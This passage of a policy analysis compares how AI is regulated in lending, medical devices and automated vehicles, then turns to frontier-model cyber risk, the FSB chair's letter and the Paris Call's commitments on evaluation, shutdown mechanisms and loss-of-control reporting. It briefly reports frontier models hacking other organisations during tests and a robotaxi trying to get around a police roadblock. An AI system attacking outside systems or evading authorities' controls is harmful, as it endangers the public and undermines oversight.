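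Many regulators and banks argue that rules on governance, models and customers already cover AI, whatever technology a lender uses. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, the regulator's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, supports the existing outcomes-based approach. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes its finding that the British framework "remains sound". Most participants in earlier AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to an official summary that RegAlert reproduces. Firms that would have to follow new rules have an obvious interest in calling them unnecessary, but the EBA's mapping gives the argument independent support.

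The claim holds up well for predicting defaults. A bank that validates the model properly will test its data, look for weak assumptions and notice when its predictions go wrong. The AI Act requires much the same work, and banks also have a financial reason to do it, because bad predictions lose money.

The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2,000 creditworthy people from one neighbourhood, and the bank would have earned €200 from each loan. The bank loses €400,000, a small sum for a large bank, while the applicants go without loans or borrow elsewhere at higher rates. A bank managing model risk could therefore rank this as a minor problem. The AI Act's rights assessment instead starts with the people the model affects.

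Consumer and discrimination law can fill the gap if authorities enforce it. Machine-learning bias often takes the form of disparate impact, in which a lender applies the same rule to everyone but the rule disadvantages one group without good reason. For example, a model that never sees an applicant's race can still produce unequal results through postcodes or shopping habits. In the US, however, the OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop examining banks for disparate impact, and in November the consumer bureau proposed to remove the concept from Regulation B.

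Evidence also suggests that banks do not apply general rules to AI thoroughly. Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank found only a few examples of firms effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI. National Law Review reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. This does not prove that the rules are inadequate, because a bank that neglects a general duty may also neglect an AI-specific one. But under a specific duty, an inspector can ask for a particular document, which makes neglect easier to spot.

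The American footnote is harder to reconcile with the claim that technology-neutral guidance can handle any model, because supervisors used it to exclude the newest ones. Their caution is understandable, since methods for validating a scoring formula do not transfer easily to an agent that can process the same application differently each time. But the exclusion means that the general rules cover the bank's current model better than its likely successor.

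### Where the four sets of rules came from

None of these rules depends on an AI summit. American supervisors wrote the original model guidance in 2011 and attribute the revision to their own experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. The Commission included credit scoring in its 2021 AI Act proposal. In Britain, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer trace the FCA's examples to a recommendation the House of Commons Treasury Committee made after an inquiry into AI in finance.

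Singapore has the closest link to an international text, though its guidelines may have influenced that text rather than followed it. MAS published its draft in November 2025, seven months before the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, and Ho Hern Shin, the MAS official who led the Board's working group, also presented the final Singapore guidelines. MAS did refer to international work when it issued them, but in terms general enough to accompany almost any AI rule of the past three years. According to The Business Times, it said that financial regulators and international bodies were highlighting the need to manage AI risks while letting firms benefit from the technology.

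## Medical devices that contain AI

A company that sells AI for diagnosing patients usually has to convince an outside reviewer before selling it, whereas a bank can generally start refusing loans with a new credit model once its own staff have validated it. Device regulators also have their own international forum, so medicine is a good test of Turobov and colleagues' view that countries agree more easily on AI within a single field.

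### How an X-ray tool reaches patients

Suppose a company has trained a model to find signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. Device law starts with the intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, which patients it is meant for and who will use it. A tool that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check needs less evidence than one that shows a family doctor which patients don't need a radiologist, even if both contain the same model.

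A device's purpose largely determines its risk class. The EU has four classes, from class I for the simplest products to class III for the riskiest. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Manufacturers can certify many class I devices themselves, but a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national authority, must assess devices in class IIa and above. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, reviews the devices itself.

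The manufacturer then has to provide clinical evidence. Suppose it tests the tool on 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. The tool flags 92 of the 100, but also 190 of the 1,900 healthy patients, so only about one in three flagged patients has the disease. That may be acceptable if a radiologist looks at every flagged image, but unacceptable if a flag sends the patient straight to surgery. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), bases the judgement on how serious the disease is, whether later checks can catch errors, and whether the output triggers treatment automatically, but it sets no pass mark.

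After the sale, the manufacturer has to watch for incidents and declining performance. Performance can decline even if the model stays the same, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different from the training data. The manufacturer is legally responsible for this monitoring, but the hospital has most of the data, so in practice the two have to share the work.

### The regulators' forum and its ten principles

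*IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (Pugh and Loh, 2026) lists the twelve members of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF): Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Like the Basel Committee, the IMDRF writes texts that its members then have to put into their own rules.

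IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) contains ten principles, ranging from understanding the device's purpose to monitoring it in use. Several are precise enough to catch mistakes. The fourth calls for training data and test data to be independent. If a tool were trained on a patient's January X-ray and tested on the same patient's March X-ray, it could score well by recognising the patient's ribs. The third calls for data that represent the intended patients, including by age, sex and ethnicity. The seventh calls for the manufacturer to test the doctor and the software together, because a radiologist who trusts the tool too much may stop looking at the areas it leaves unmarked.

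The principles predate the summits. The American, Canadian and British regulators published the first version on 27 October 2021, according to the British regulator's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (MHRA, 2021). That version named the forum as one of the bodies that could take the work further. The forum published its own version in January 2025, which *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes as "practically identical" to the first.

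The three regulators that wrote the original principles are the clearest adopters, and they adopted them as advice. Britain published them as guidance. FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a page on the US regulator's website, now presents the forum's version as principles that can inform a manufacturer's work. A company that ignored them would break no rule, though it might struggle to persuade a reviewer that its evidence was sound.

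The other members can agree to a text in the forum without applying it at home. In September 2026 the forum published a status report that grades each authority on each document (IMDRF, 2026). A document counts as implemented only if the authority follows all its relevant elements, which the forum expects to take at least a year. It can take much longer. In 2013 the forum issued guidance on unique device identification, a system of codes for tracing individual products. IMDRF (2026) lists eight authorities that have implemented it, including those of the EU, China and the United States. Four, including Britain and Japan, have done so in part, while Canada and Argentina (an observer) have not. Regulators can check a product code more easily than they can check whether a company's data represent its patients.

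### When the model changes after approval

Suppose a company wants to retrain its X-ray tool on images from newer scanners a year after approval. If every retraining needs a full review, patients may wait months for the better model. Without any reviews, the product used in the hospital could gradually become one that nobody has assessed.

In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing future changes to the device for the FDA to approve in advance. Congress explicitly authorised these plans in 2022, though the FDA had accepted some before then, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's final guidance on the plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown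 and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can make changes covered by the plan without a new application, while other changes can still require one.

In August 2026 IMDRF published its own version of the idea, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. In a plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes each change and the reason for it, sets out how it will test and release the change, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria beforehand, and they should be quantitative and clinically meaningful.

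For the X-ray tool, the plan might require the retrained model to find at least 90% of cancers, with false alarms in no more than 10% of healthy patients and no drop of more than two percentage points for any listed group. Suppose the new version finds 95% of cancers overall, but only 86% among women under 50, down from 91%. The company has to keep the old version in use, even though the overall rate improved. Without the plan, it might have reported only the overall rate.

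The plan cannot extend the tool to a new purpose, such as finding broken ribs. It can allow hospitals to receive different updates to suit their patients or equipment. This may well improve results, but two hospitals with the same product could then be using different models, and doctors would learn less about one from a study of the other.

EU device law has no equally explicit system. A manufacturer must report significant changes to its notified body, which decides whether to reassess the device. The AI Act comes closer to the American approach. It defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

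| Change to the X-ray tool | United States, with an approved plan | EU device law | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes its tests | No new application | Notified body may need to review it | No new assessment, if the original one covered it |
| Retraining outside the plan | New application if the change is significant enough | Notified body may need to review it | New assessment if it affects compliance |
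| New purpose, such as finding broken ribs | New application | New assessment | New assessment |

The mismatch in the first row could cause trouble even within the EU, where the same retraining might need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under device law. A company with a plan approved in the United States could also update its tool there months before it can update the version used in the EU. The forum warns manufacturers that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans at all.

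Europe may move towards the American position. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee proposed that certain updates should no longer trigger a full new assessment, according to Calea Europeană's Romanian news article *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Britain is considering approval in stages. Its government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare, including staged authorisations and stronger monitoring after sale, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

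### One European law or two

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products on its first list, which includes medical devices, but apply to those on its second list only through the laws specific to those products. The Act will cover the X-ray tool, though Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that it may not cover some class I software, because makers can certify that software themselves.

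Since late 2025 the EU has been arguing over whether to move medical devices to the second list. The Commission proposed the move on 16 December 2025, as part of a reform of device law intended, according to the European Parliament (2025), to reduce the burden on manufacturers. In March 2026 Parliament voted to abolish the first list, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), but the member states did not agree. The deal of 7 May removed machinery from the first list but kept medical devices on it. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, attributed the difference to sustained pressure from Germany on behalf of industry.

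Manufacturers want a single route through device law. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that this would give companies legal certainty and notified bodies clear criteria. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology lobby, adds that 95% of Europe's device companies are small or medium-sized firms or fast-growing young companies. It also claims that leaving the first list saves a typical small firm up to €600,000 in the first year, but that estimate is for machinery.

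The term "double assessment" is slightly misleading because the AI Act lets a notified body with the right expertise check the AI requirements during the ordinary device assessment. The X-ray company could therefore go through a single procedure, but it would still have to interpret two laws and produce evidence for both, which is a real burden for a firm with one regulatory specialist.

Consumer and patient advocates fear that a single route would weaken protection. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, objected in March that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. It did not accept that copying the requirements into device law later would close the gap. *AI Act Updates Risk ‘Consumer Harm’ From Medical Devices* (Underwood, 2026) reports that other civil society organisations warned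 of "consumer harm".

How much protection patients would lose depends on what the AI Act adds. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026), a law firm's commentary that favours device law, concedes that the Act covers training data quality and bias more explicitly. If the X-ray company had trained its model almost entirely on men, a good assessor would probably object under either law, since the tool might miss cancers in women. Under the AI Act, the assessor could cite a specific duty to examine the data for bias. The Act also gives hospitals duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the system, whereas device law mostly regulates manufacturers.

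Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi said that putting all the AI rules for devices into device law would bring legal clarity and coherence, as quoted in Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*. This is less reassuring because the same reform would also loosen device law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that notified bodies would audit manufacturers every two years, that companies would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, and that some software would drop to a lower risk class. Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* adds that manufacturers could use published studies that no independent expert has reviewed. Each change may be defensible, because slow certification also harms patients who are waiting for a useful device. But anyone who argues that device law already protects patients well enough has to show that it would still do so after the reform.

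If the reform moved a piece of software down to class I and its maker could certify it alone, the software could no longer be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, even if the Act itself were not amended. In its August digest (2026), Arnold & Porter does not expect Parliament's draft to widen class I much for software.

As of early December 2026, the May deal is law, and devices remain subject to both device law and the AI Act, whose duties for them apply from August 2028. The Commission can limit overlapping duties for devices, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) notes that this concession is narrower than the one for machinery. The debate has continued in the separate reform of device law, on which Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules specific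 to devices. It also wants rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices, which answers part of the critics' complaint. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow. Manufacturers therefore have to prepare for duties that may change before they take effect.

### A chatbot that nobody sold as a device

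Suppose a doctor at the same hospital pastes a patient's symptoms and test results into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The developer sells the chatbot as an assistant for any kind of work and makes no medical claims. Device law depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so the chatbot is generally not a medical device. Unlike the X-ray tool, which does a narrower job, the chatbot has not been assessed by a notified body, and its developer does not have to run a clinical study or report a missed diagnosis to the device regulator.

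Under other laws, the doctor is still responsible for the patient's care, the hospital has to protect the patient's data, and in the EU the developer has to meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. None of these duties requires evidence that the chatbot diagnoses well.

A company that builds the model into a diagnostic product and sells that product gives the model a medical purpose, and so becomes a device manufacturer responsible for the whole system. The forum's 2026 draft tells such companies to check the supplier's version history and support commitments, test for invented answers, and allow for the likelihood that the model's training data do not represent their patients. They also have to plan for the supplier changing the model, which could make the device worse even if the manufacturer has changed nothing.

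A hospital may also have made a device if its own engineers connect the model to patient records and set it up to suggest diagnoses. EU law allows hospitals to make devices for their own use without assessment by a notified body if, among other conditions, the device meets the basic safety requirements and no suitable product is on the market. Because the AI Act's product rule depends on an outside assessment, such a tool might also avoid the Act's high-risk duties. Emergency triage is an exception, because the Act lists it as a high-risk use in its own right.

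Adding one function can turn clerical software into a medical device. Software that records and transcribes a consultation is clerical, but if it also suggests possible diagnoses, it is probably a device. British regulators published guidance on these "ambient voice" tools in July 2026. A supplier could add the diagnostic function in an ordinary software update, and the hospital might not notice that the software now needs clinical evidence.

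A hospital that uses a general-purpose model could reasonably borrow some of the device rules. It could fix the model version in its contract, test the model on past cases before any doctor sees its answers, and repeat the test whenever the version changes. At present these steps are mostly voluntary. The developer of a general-purpose model can replace it overnight, without the permission that a company may need to retrain an X-ray tool.

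### Where the agreement came from

The summits had no visible influence on these texts. The forum's machine learning principles cite only its own earlier documents. Its paper on change plans also cites a software standard and earlier principles published on the FDA's website. A declaration can influence a committee that does not cite it, but regulators wrote the principles before the first summit, and the change plans began in American practice. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the forum, so the governments that found it hardest to agree on a summit text with any testing requirement share a text on how to test medical AI.

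The forum's texts do not set a common rule, however. They cover software with a medical purpose and describe what manufacturers should do, but any legal duty comes from national or European law. The forum leaves the manufacturer and its reviewer to choose the measure of success. In the United States the reviewer is a public official, while in Europe the reviewer usually works for a body that the manufacturer pays. The forum's 2026 draft states that it "does not imply a convergence of regulations across jurisdictions".

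The forum's texts are probably most useful for sharing evidence. The draft suggests that regulators could sometimes rely on a clinical evaluation from another country if the patients, the disease and medical practice are similar enough. The X-ray company might then use its American study in Europe and add a smaller one for hospitals with different scanners. It would still need two approvals, but it would not have to repeat the full study on another 2,000 people.

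## Automated vehicles and the United Nations vehicle agreements

Medical device regulators agree on advice that each then decides how to use, but two treaties let vehicle regulators write rules together. They do this through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called WP.29. It dates from 1952 and brings governments, carmakers and technology companies together three times a year, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. On 24 June 2026, it adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, with the backing of the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain.

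### Two treaties, two votes

Under the 1958 agreement, a public authority approves each type of vehicle or component before anyone sells it. Countries that apply one of the agreement's regulations accept each other's approvals under it, so a headlamp that passes in Germany does not need a second test in Japan. This mutual recognition is stronger than anything banks or device makers have. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the agreement has 62 parties. Australia is one of them, although it issues no type approvals itself.

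American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the government intervenes later through investigations and recalls. The 1998 agreement accommodates this system. It produces global technical regulations, which have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law, and it doesn't require countries to accept foreign approvals. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party should start the process of adopting all or part of a new regulation. A party that decides it cannot do so must give WP.29 its reason in writing. This duty is mild, but it goes further than a summit declaration, which governments can ignore without giving a reason.

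WP.29 passed the same rules under the 1958 and 1998 treaties on the same day. More than half of the parties to the 1958 treaty voted, all in favour, and 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the 1998 version. That version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, does not bind a country until that country adopts it.

The version under the 1958 Agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take 13 objections from the 62 parties. Otherwise it will take effect around 30 January 2027, though any country can opt out.

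WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also had to amend about 90 existing regulations, partly so that they still made sense for a car without a steering wheel or pedals.

Mutual recognition applies to a car's approval, but national traffic law still determines where the car may drive itself. Experts are drafting a rule for a lamp that shows other road users when the automated system is driving. According to a draft on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes the forum's documents, the lamp would switch on automatically in countries that require it and stay off in countries that ban it.

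### What the manufacturer has to prove

The rules apply from Level 3 on the usual scale of automation. At that level the car drives, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to intervene quickly, at least in limited areas (The Star, *UN*, 2024). Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. Cruise control and lane-keeping, which require the driver to watch the road, fall under other regulations.

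Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts, sets out what a manufacturer has to do. The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the system may drive, such as motorways in dry weather. It then needs an audited safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures that keep the product safe from design to retirement. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and puts the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. After the sale, it monitors performance and reports serious events. Every vehicle must also carry a data recorder.

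A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars stay out of closed roads. It could argue that the software recognises cones, barriers and police signals in all the conditions the car may operate in. The evidence might be thousands of simulated closures, some track runs and a log of real encounters. An assessor could reject the claim if nobody had tested a knocked-over cone at night.

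The table separates what an inspector can check from what someone has to judge. The details come from the January 2026 draft.

| Requirement | Can be checked | Rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Whether procedures and records exist | Whether they are good enough |
| Testing | The result of each test | Which situations are "reasonably foreseeable", and how many tests suffice |
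| Safety case | Whether each claim has evidence | Whether the remaining risk is reasonable |
| Driving | Particular actions, such as staying put after a collision | Whether the system drives as well as a "competent and careful human driver" |
| Reporting in service | Whether a tow truck removed the vehicle | Whether the event says anything about safety |
| Data recorder | Whether it is fitted and stores the required data | Very little |

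The drafters chose this balance deliberately. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

### Who is a competent and careful driver?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association, supported the global regulation but objected in its comments to NHTSA that the January draft neither defined the careful driver's performance nor explained how to show that a car matched it. It also objected to the injury threshold for reporting, "medical attention", which could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Carmakers have an interest in fewer duties, but the association could cite NHTSA's own admission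 that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards do not yet exist.

The official guidance does not give a number either. A draft passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general point of comparison. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and no approach counts as better than the others. One company could therefore compare crash rates, and another could compare reactions in a set of dangerous situations.

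Research on the warning signs of crashes may produce better measures. In October, the European Commission presented a test of two measures, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, distance to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. That is useful for monitoring a fleet, but not accurate enough to serve as a pass mark for approving a car.

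According to a document list from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain told the drafting group that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

Mutual recognition makes these gaps more serious. If one national authority accepts a weak safety case, the approval is valid in every country that applies the regulation, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply where assessors are easiest to satisfy. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles has tried to limit this by setting up workshops on how to apply the rules, which first met on 15 October. It also sent a guidance document to WP.29's November session. It is impossible to know whether authorities will interpret the rules alike until they issue the first approvals.

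### How the United States and China let driverless cars onto the road

China and the United States, where most automated vehicle activity takes place, do not belong to the 1958 agreement, so its mutual recognition does not extend to them. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate that robotaxi fleets in the two countries had grown to 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2025.

The United States has no federal safety standard written for automated driving. NHTSA collects crash reports, and in 2026 it asked to renew the reporting requirement in a streamlined form. On 31 July it opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and driving through roadworks, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

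Adopting the global regulation would be awkward under American law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether a car complies. The phrase "competent and careful" does not meet that requirement. A government review of the safety case before sale would amount to type approval, which the association believes NHTSA has no power to introduce. The association suggests a separate rule on documents and audits instead. The flexible wording that helped so many governments agree on the regulation in Geneva therefore makes it harder for the United States to adopt.

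US states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California could act without waiting for a crash or for a decision by NHTSA or the United Nations, and it could keep the cars off one type of road without closing the whole service.

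The same article cites Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On that evidence, its cars may well be safer than a careful person, though a careful person would not have tried to drive around a police roadblock. An authority applying the UN rules would have to decide how much weight to give the crash record and the roadblock incident when judging whether the system drives like a competent and careful human.

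China has tested automated vehicles in pilot and demonstration zones and is now writing mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that these standards will build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements. China may therefore turn the regulation into law before the United States does. The extra detail could make compliance with the Chinese rules easier to check. However, a car that satisfies the UN regulation in Germany might still fail in China, where the German approval has no legal force.

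François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that the regulation's main achievement is to replace fragmented national approaches. That fairly describes what the 1958 countries will have if Regulation No. 185 takes effect. The United States and China so far have only a shared template.

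### Why the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law

Cars are on the AI Act's second list of products, so the Act's high-risk duties apply to manufacturers only through vehicle law. The Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires safety management, tests in relevant traffic scenarios, checks on simulation results and reports from vehicles in use. It covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, as well as automated valet parking. The maker of a driverless shuttle therefore had duties much like those in the AI Act two years before the Act became law. Applying both laws directly would have caused the same dispute over double assessment that medical device makers are still having.

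Vehicle law seems weaker on the AI inside the car. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system, in line with ISO/IEC 42001, that would cover training data, model development and changes to the model. One stated advantage is that manufacturers would not need a new approval for every model update. This might spare them the delays that X-ray companies face, though authorities would have to rely more on the company's process than they do now and less on inspecting the product.

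### What cars have that general-purpose models lack

The AI summits had no visible influence on the vehicle rules. The group that drafted the rules began work in 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit, and its members had practical reasons to finish.

Trade was the main incentive for the vehicle agreements. Manufacturers feared that a car developed for one market would be shut out of others, and mutual recognition lets one approval cover dozens of markets where a car cannot be sold without one. Developers of general-purpose models have much less to gain from such a treaty. Outside China, hardly any government makes them obtain permission before release, so there is no approval for other countries to recognise. Their interest may grow as the EU, California and New York add separate duties, but a company can usually meet three sets of reporting rules by hiring a few more lawyers.

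A car is also a defined product. A manufacturer can limit its system to certain roads and weather, and regulators everywhere agree that it should not hit people. The details still take work. In May the experts discussed a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. A committee can eventually settle such questions. A general-purpose model, by contrast, might write a poem, a loan assessment and a piece of malware in the same hour, and there is no careful human who does all the same work to compare it with. Governments also disagree about which political answers count as harmful.

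These governments also have practice writing vehicle rules together, and the number 185 gives some idea of how often they have done so. Approval authorities know one another, and many have accepted foreign certificates for decades, whereas the AI safety institutes ran their first joint test only in 2024.

Vehicle regulators are obliged to accept another authority's judgement, backed by audits and reports after the sale, even though experience has not given them a precise measure of safe driving. Governments could in principle do the same for a narrow part of AI testing long before they agree on how dangerous a model may be. For example, they could accept each other's audits of how a developer secures its model weights, though they would first have to require those audits at home.

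Cars may lose some of these advantages as their software changes. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. These systems are adaptable and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to find out why a car using one crashed. The group's final proposals for amending the rules are due by January 2029.

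## The Paris Call and the cyber risk of frontier models

Rules for cars, medical devices and loans apply to the companies that make or use a product. They offer less protection when an outside attacker uses a frontier model against a bank. The bank may have no contract with the model's developer, and the bank's supervisor usually has no power over the developer or the attacker. During 2026, central bankers, governments and developers responded to this risk in quite different ways.

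Large programs nearly always contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read data or take control. An attacker who finds such a flaw can write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The software's maker can remove the flaw with a patch, but every customer then has to install it. Suppose 300 banks use the same payment program, its maker releases a patch, and a careful bank needs two weeks to test it. An attacker can compare the new version with the old one and see roughly where the flaw was. If a specialist needs a month to turn that into a working exploit, most banks will have installed the patch in time. But if a model can do it in an afternoon, each bank has to choose between running software it hasn't tested and staying open to attack. After its June meeting, the FSB noted that patching was important but "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed".

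### Mythos and the American access order

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*, the company at first let only selected organisations use it, for defensive cybersecurity. They could use it to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

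Two months later, the US Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column, calls the order "completely unimplementable", since many of the people working on the models at Anthropic were foreigners. Anthropic suspended access to both models. Less than two weeks later, after the company had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to work more closely with the authorities, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access. The government then lifted the controls on Fable 5, which has more guardrails. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to vetted partners, on strict terms.

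A government ordered a company to withdraw its best products and the company complied, an effect no summit declaration has ever had. But the order based access on nationality, which is a poor guide to how safely someone would use a model. A bank in Ohio could regain access while a bank in Frankfurt with the same controls could not, and the Frankfurt bank would still be exposed to any attacker who obtained a similar model elsewhere.

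DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reports that AI access became a main topic at the G7 summit in France that month. France and the Paris Peace Forum later held a roundtable on the same problem at the United Nations. The invitation, in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, describes states trying to understand a fast-moving threat "while drawing on the same models for their own defence".

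The second Business Standard column says Washington's order may have been partly meant to put pressure on Anthropic, which had tried to impose ethical limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology. It also cites reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss banning exports of their best models. If both governments kept their countries' strongest models at home, hospitals and banks everywhere else would depend on separate US and Chinese licensing decisions for their defences.

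Over the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### What the Financial Stability Board's chair asked for

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, before they met in Asheville, North Carolina. He named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier models. *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a summary on the law blog Regulation Tomorrow, adds that the letter describes a possible change in the speed, scale and economics of attacks. The economics may matter most to small institutions. Attackers have had little reason to spend six months of a skilled team's time on a credit union with 4,000 members, but they might target one if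 a model could do the work in an hour.

The letter also covers the suppliers that many banks share. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's concern about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", such as the few companies that run most cloud computing. An attack on one of them could stop payments at dozens of banks, even if each had done everything its supervisors asked. Bailey therefore wanted firms to prepare for several institutions failing at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, without relying on any software that survived the attack.

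Banks can do that work themselves, but they have no say over which models developers release. Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) quotes the request that governments make safe release a priority "on a global basis".

Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* also quotes the point that differences between countries' laws, cyber capability and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". This is a stronger argument for consistency than exists in most sectors. A bank does some work twice when two countries regulate credit models differently, but if they regulate the release of hacking tools differently, someone can use a model from the laxer country to attack a cloud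 company in the stricter one and leave customers in a third unable to pay their rent.

The letter imposed no duties, and the FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its twelve practices for AI, then still in draft, deal with how banks use AI themselves. Supervisors could act faster on the firms they already oversee. The European Central Bank, for example, asked eurozone banks to present plans for dealing with the new threat by 31 October.

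### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is a different text from the Paris summit statement of February 2025 and much more concerned with danger. The fullest account of its contents, based on a communiqué from the French presidency, is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories made three commitments:

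1. **A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.** Evaluations should look especially at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at loss of control. Signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in standard formats and collect them in one public repository.
2. **Responsibilities that depend on each signatory's role.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, set up ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
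3. **Early warnings and reports of serious incidents.** These include cyber incidents and possible losses of control. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism.

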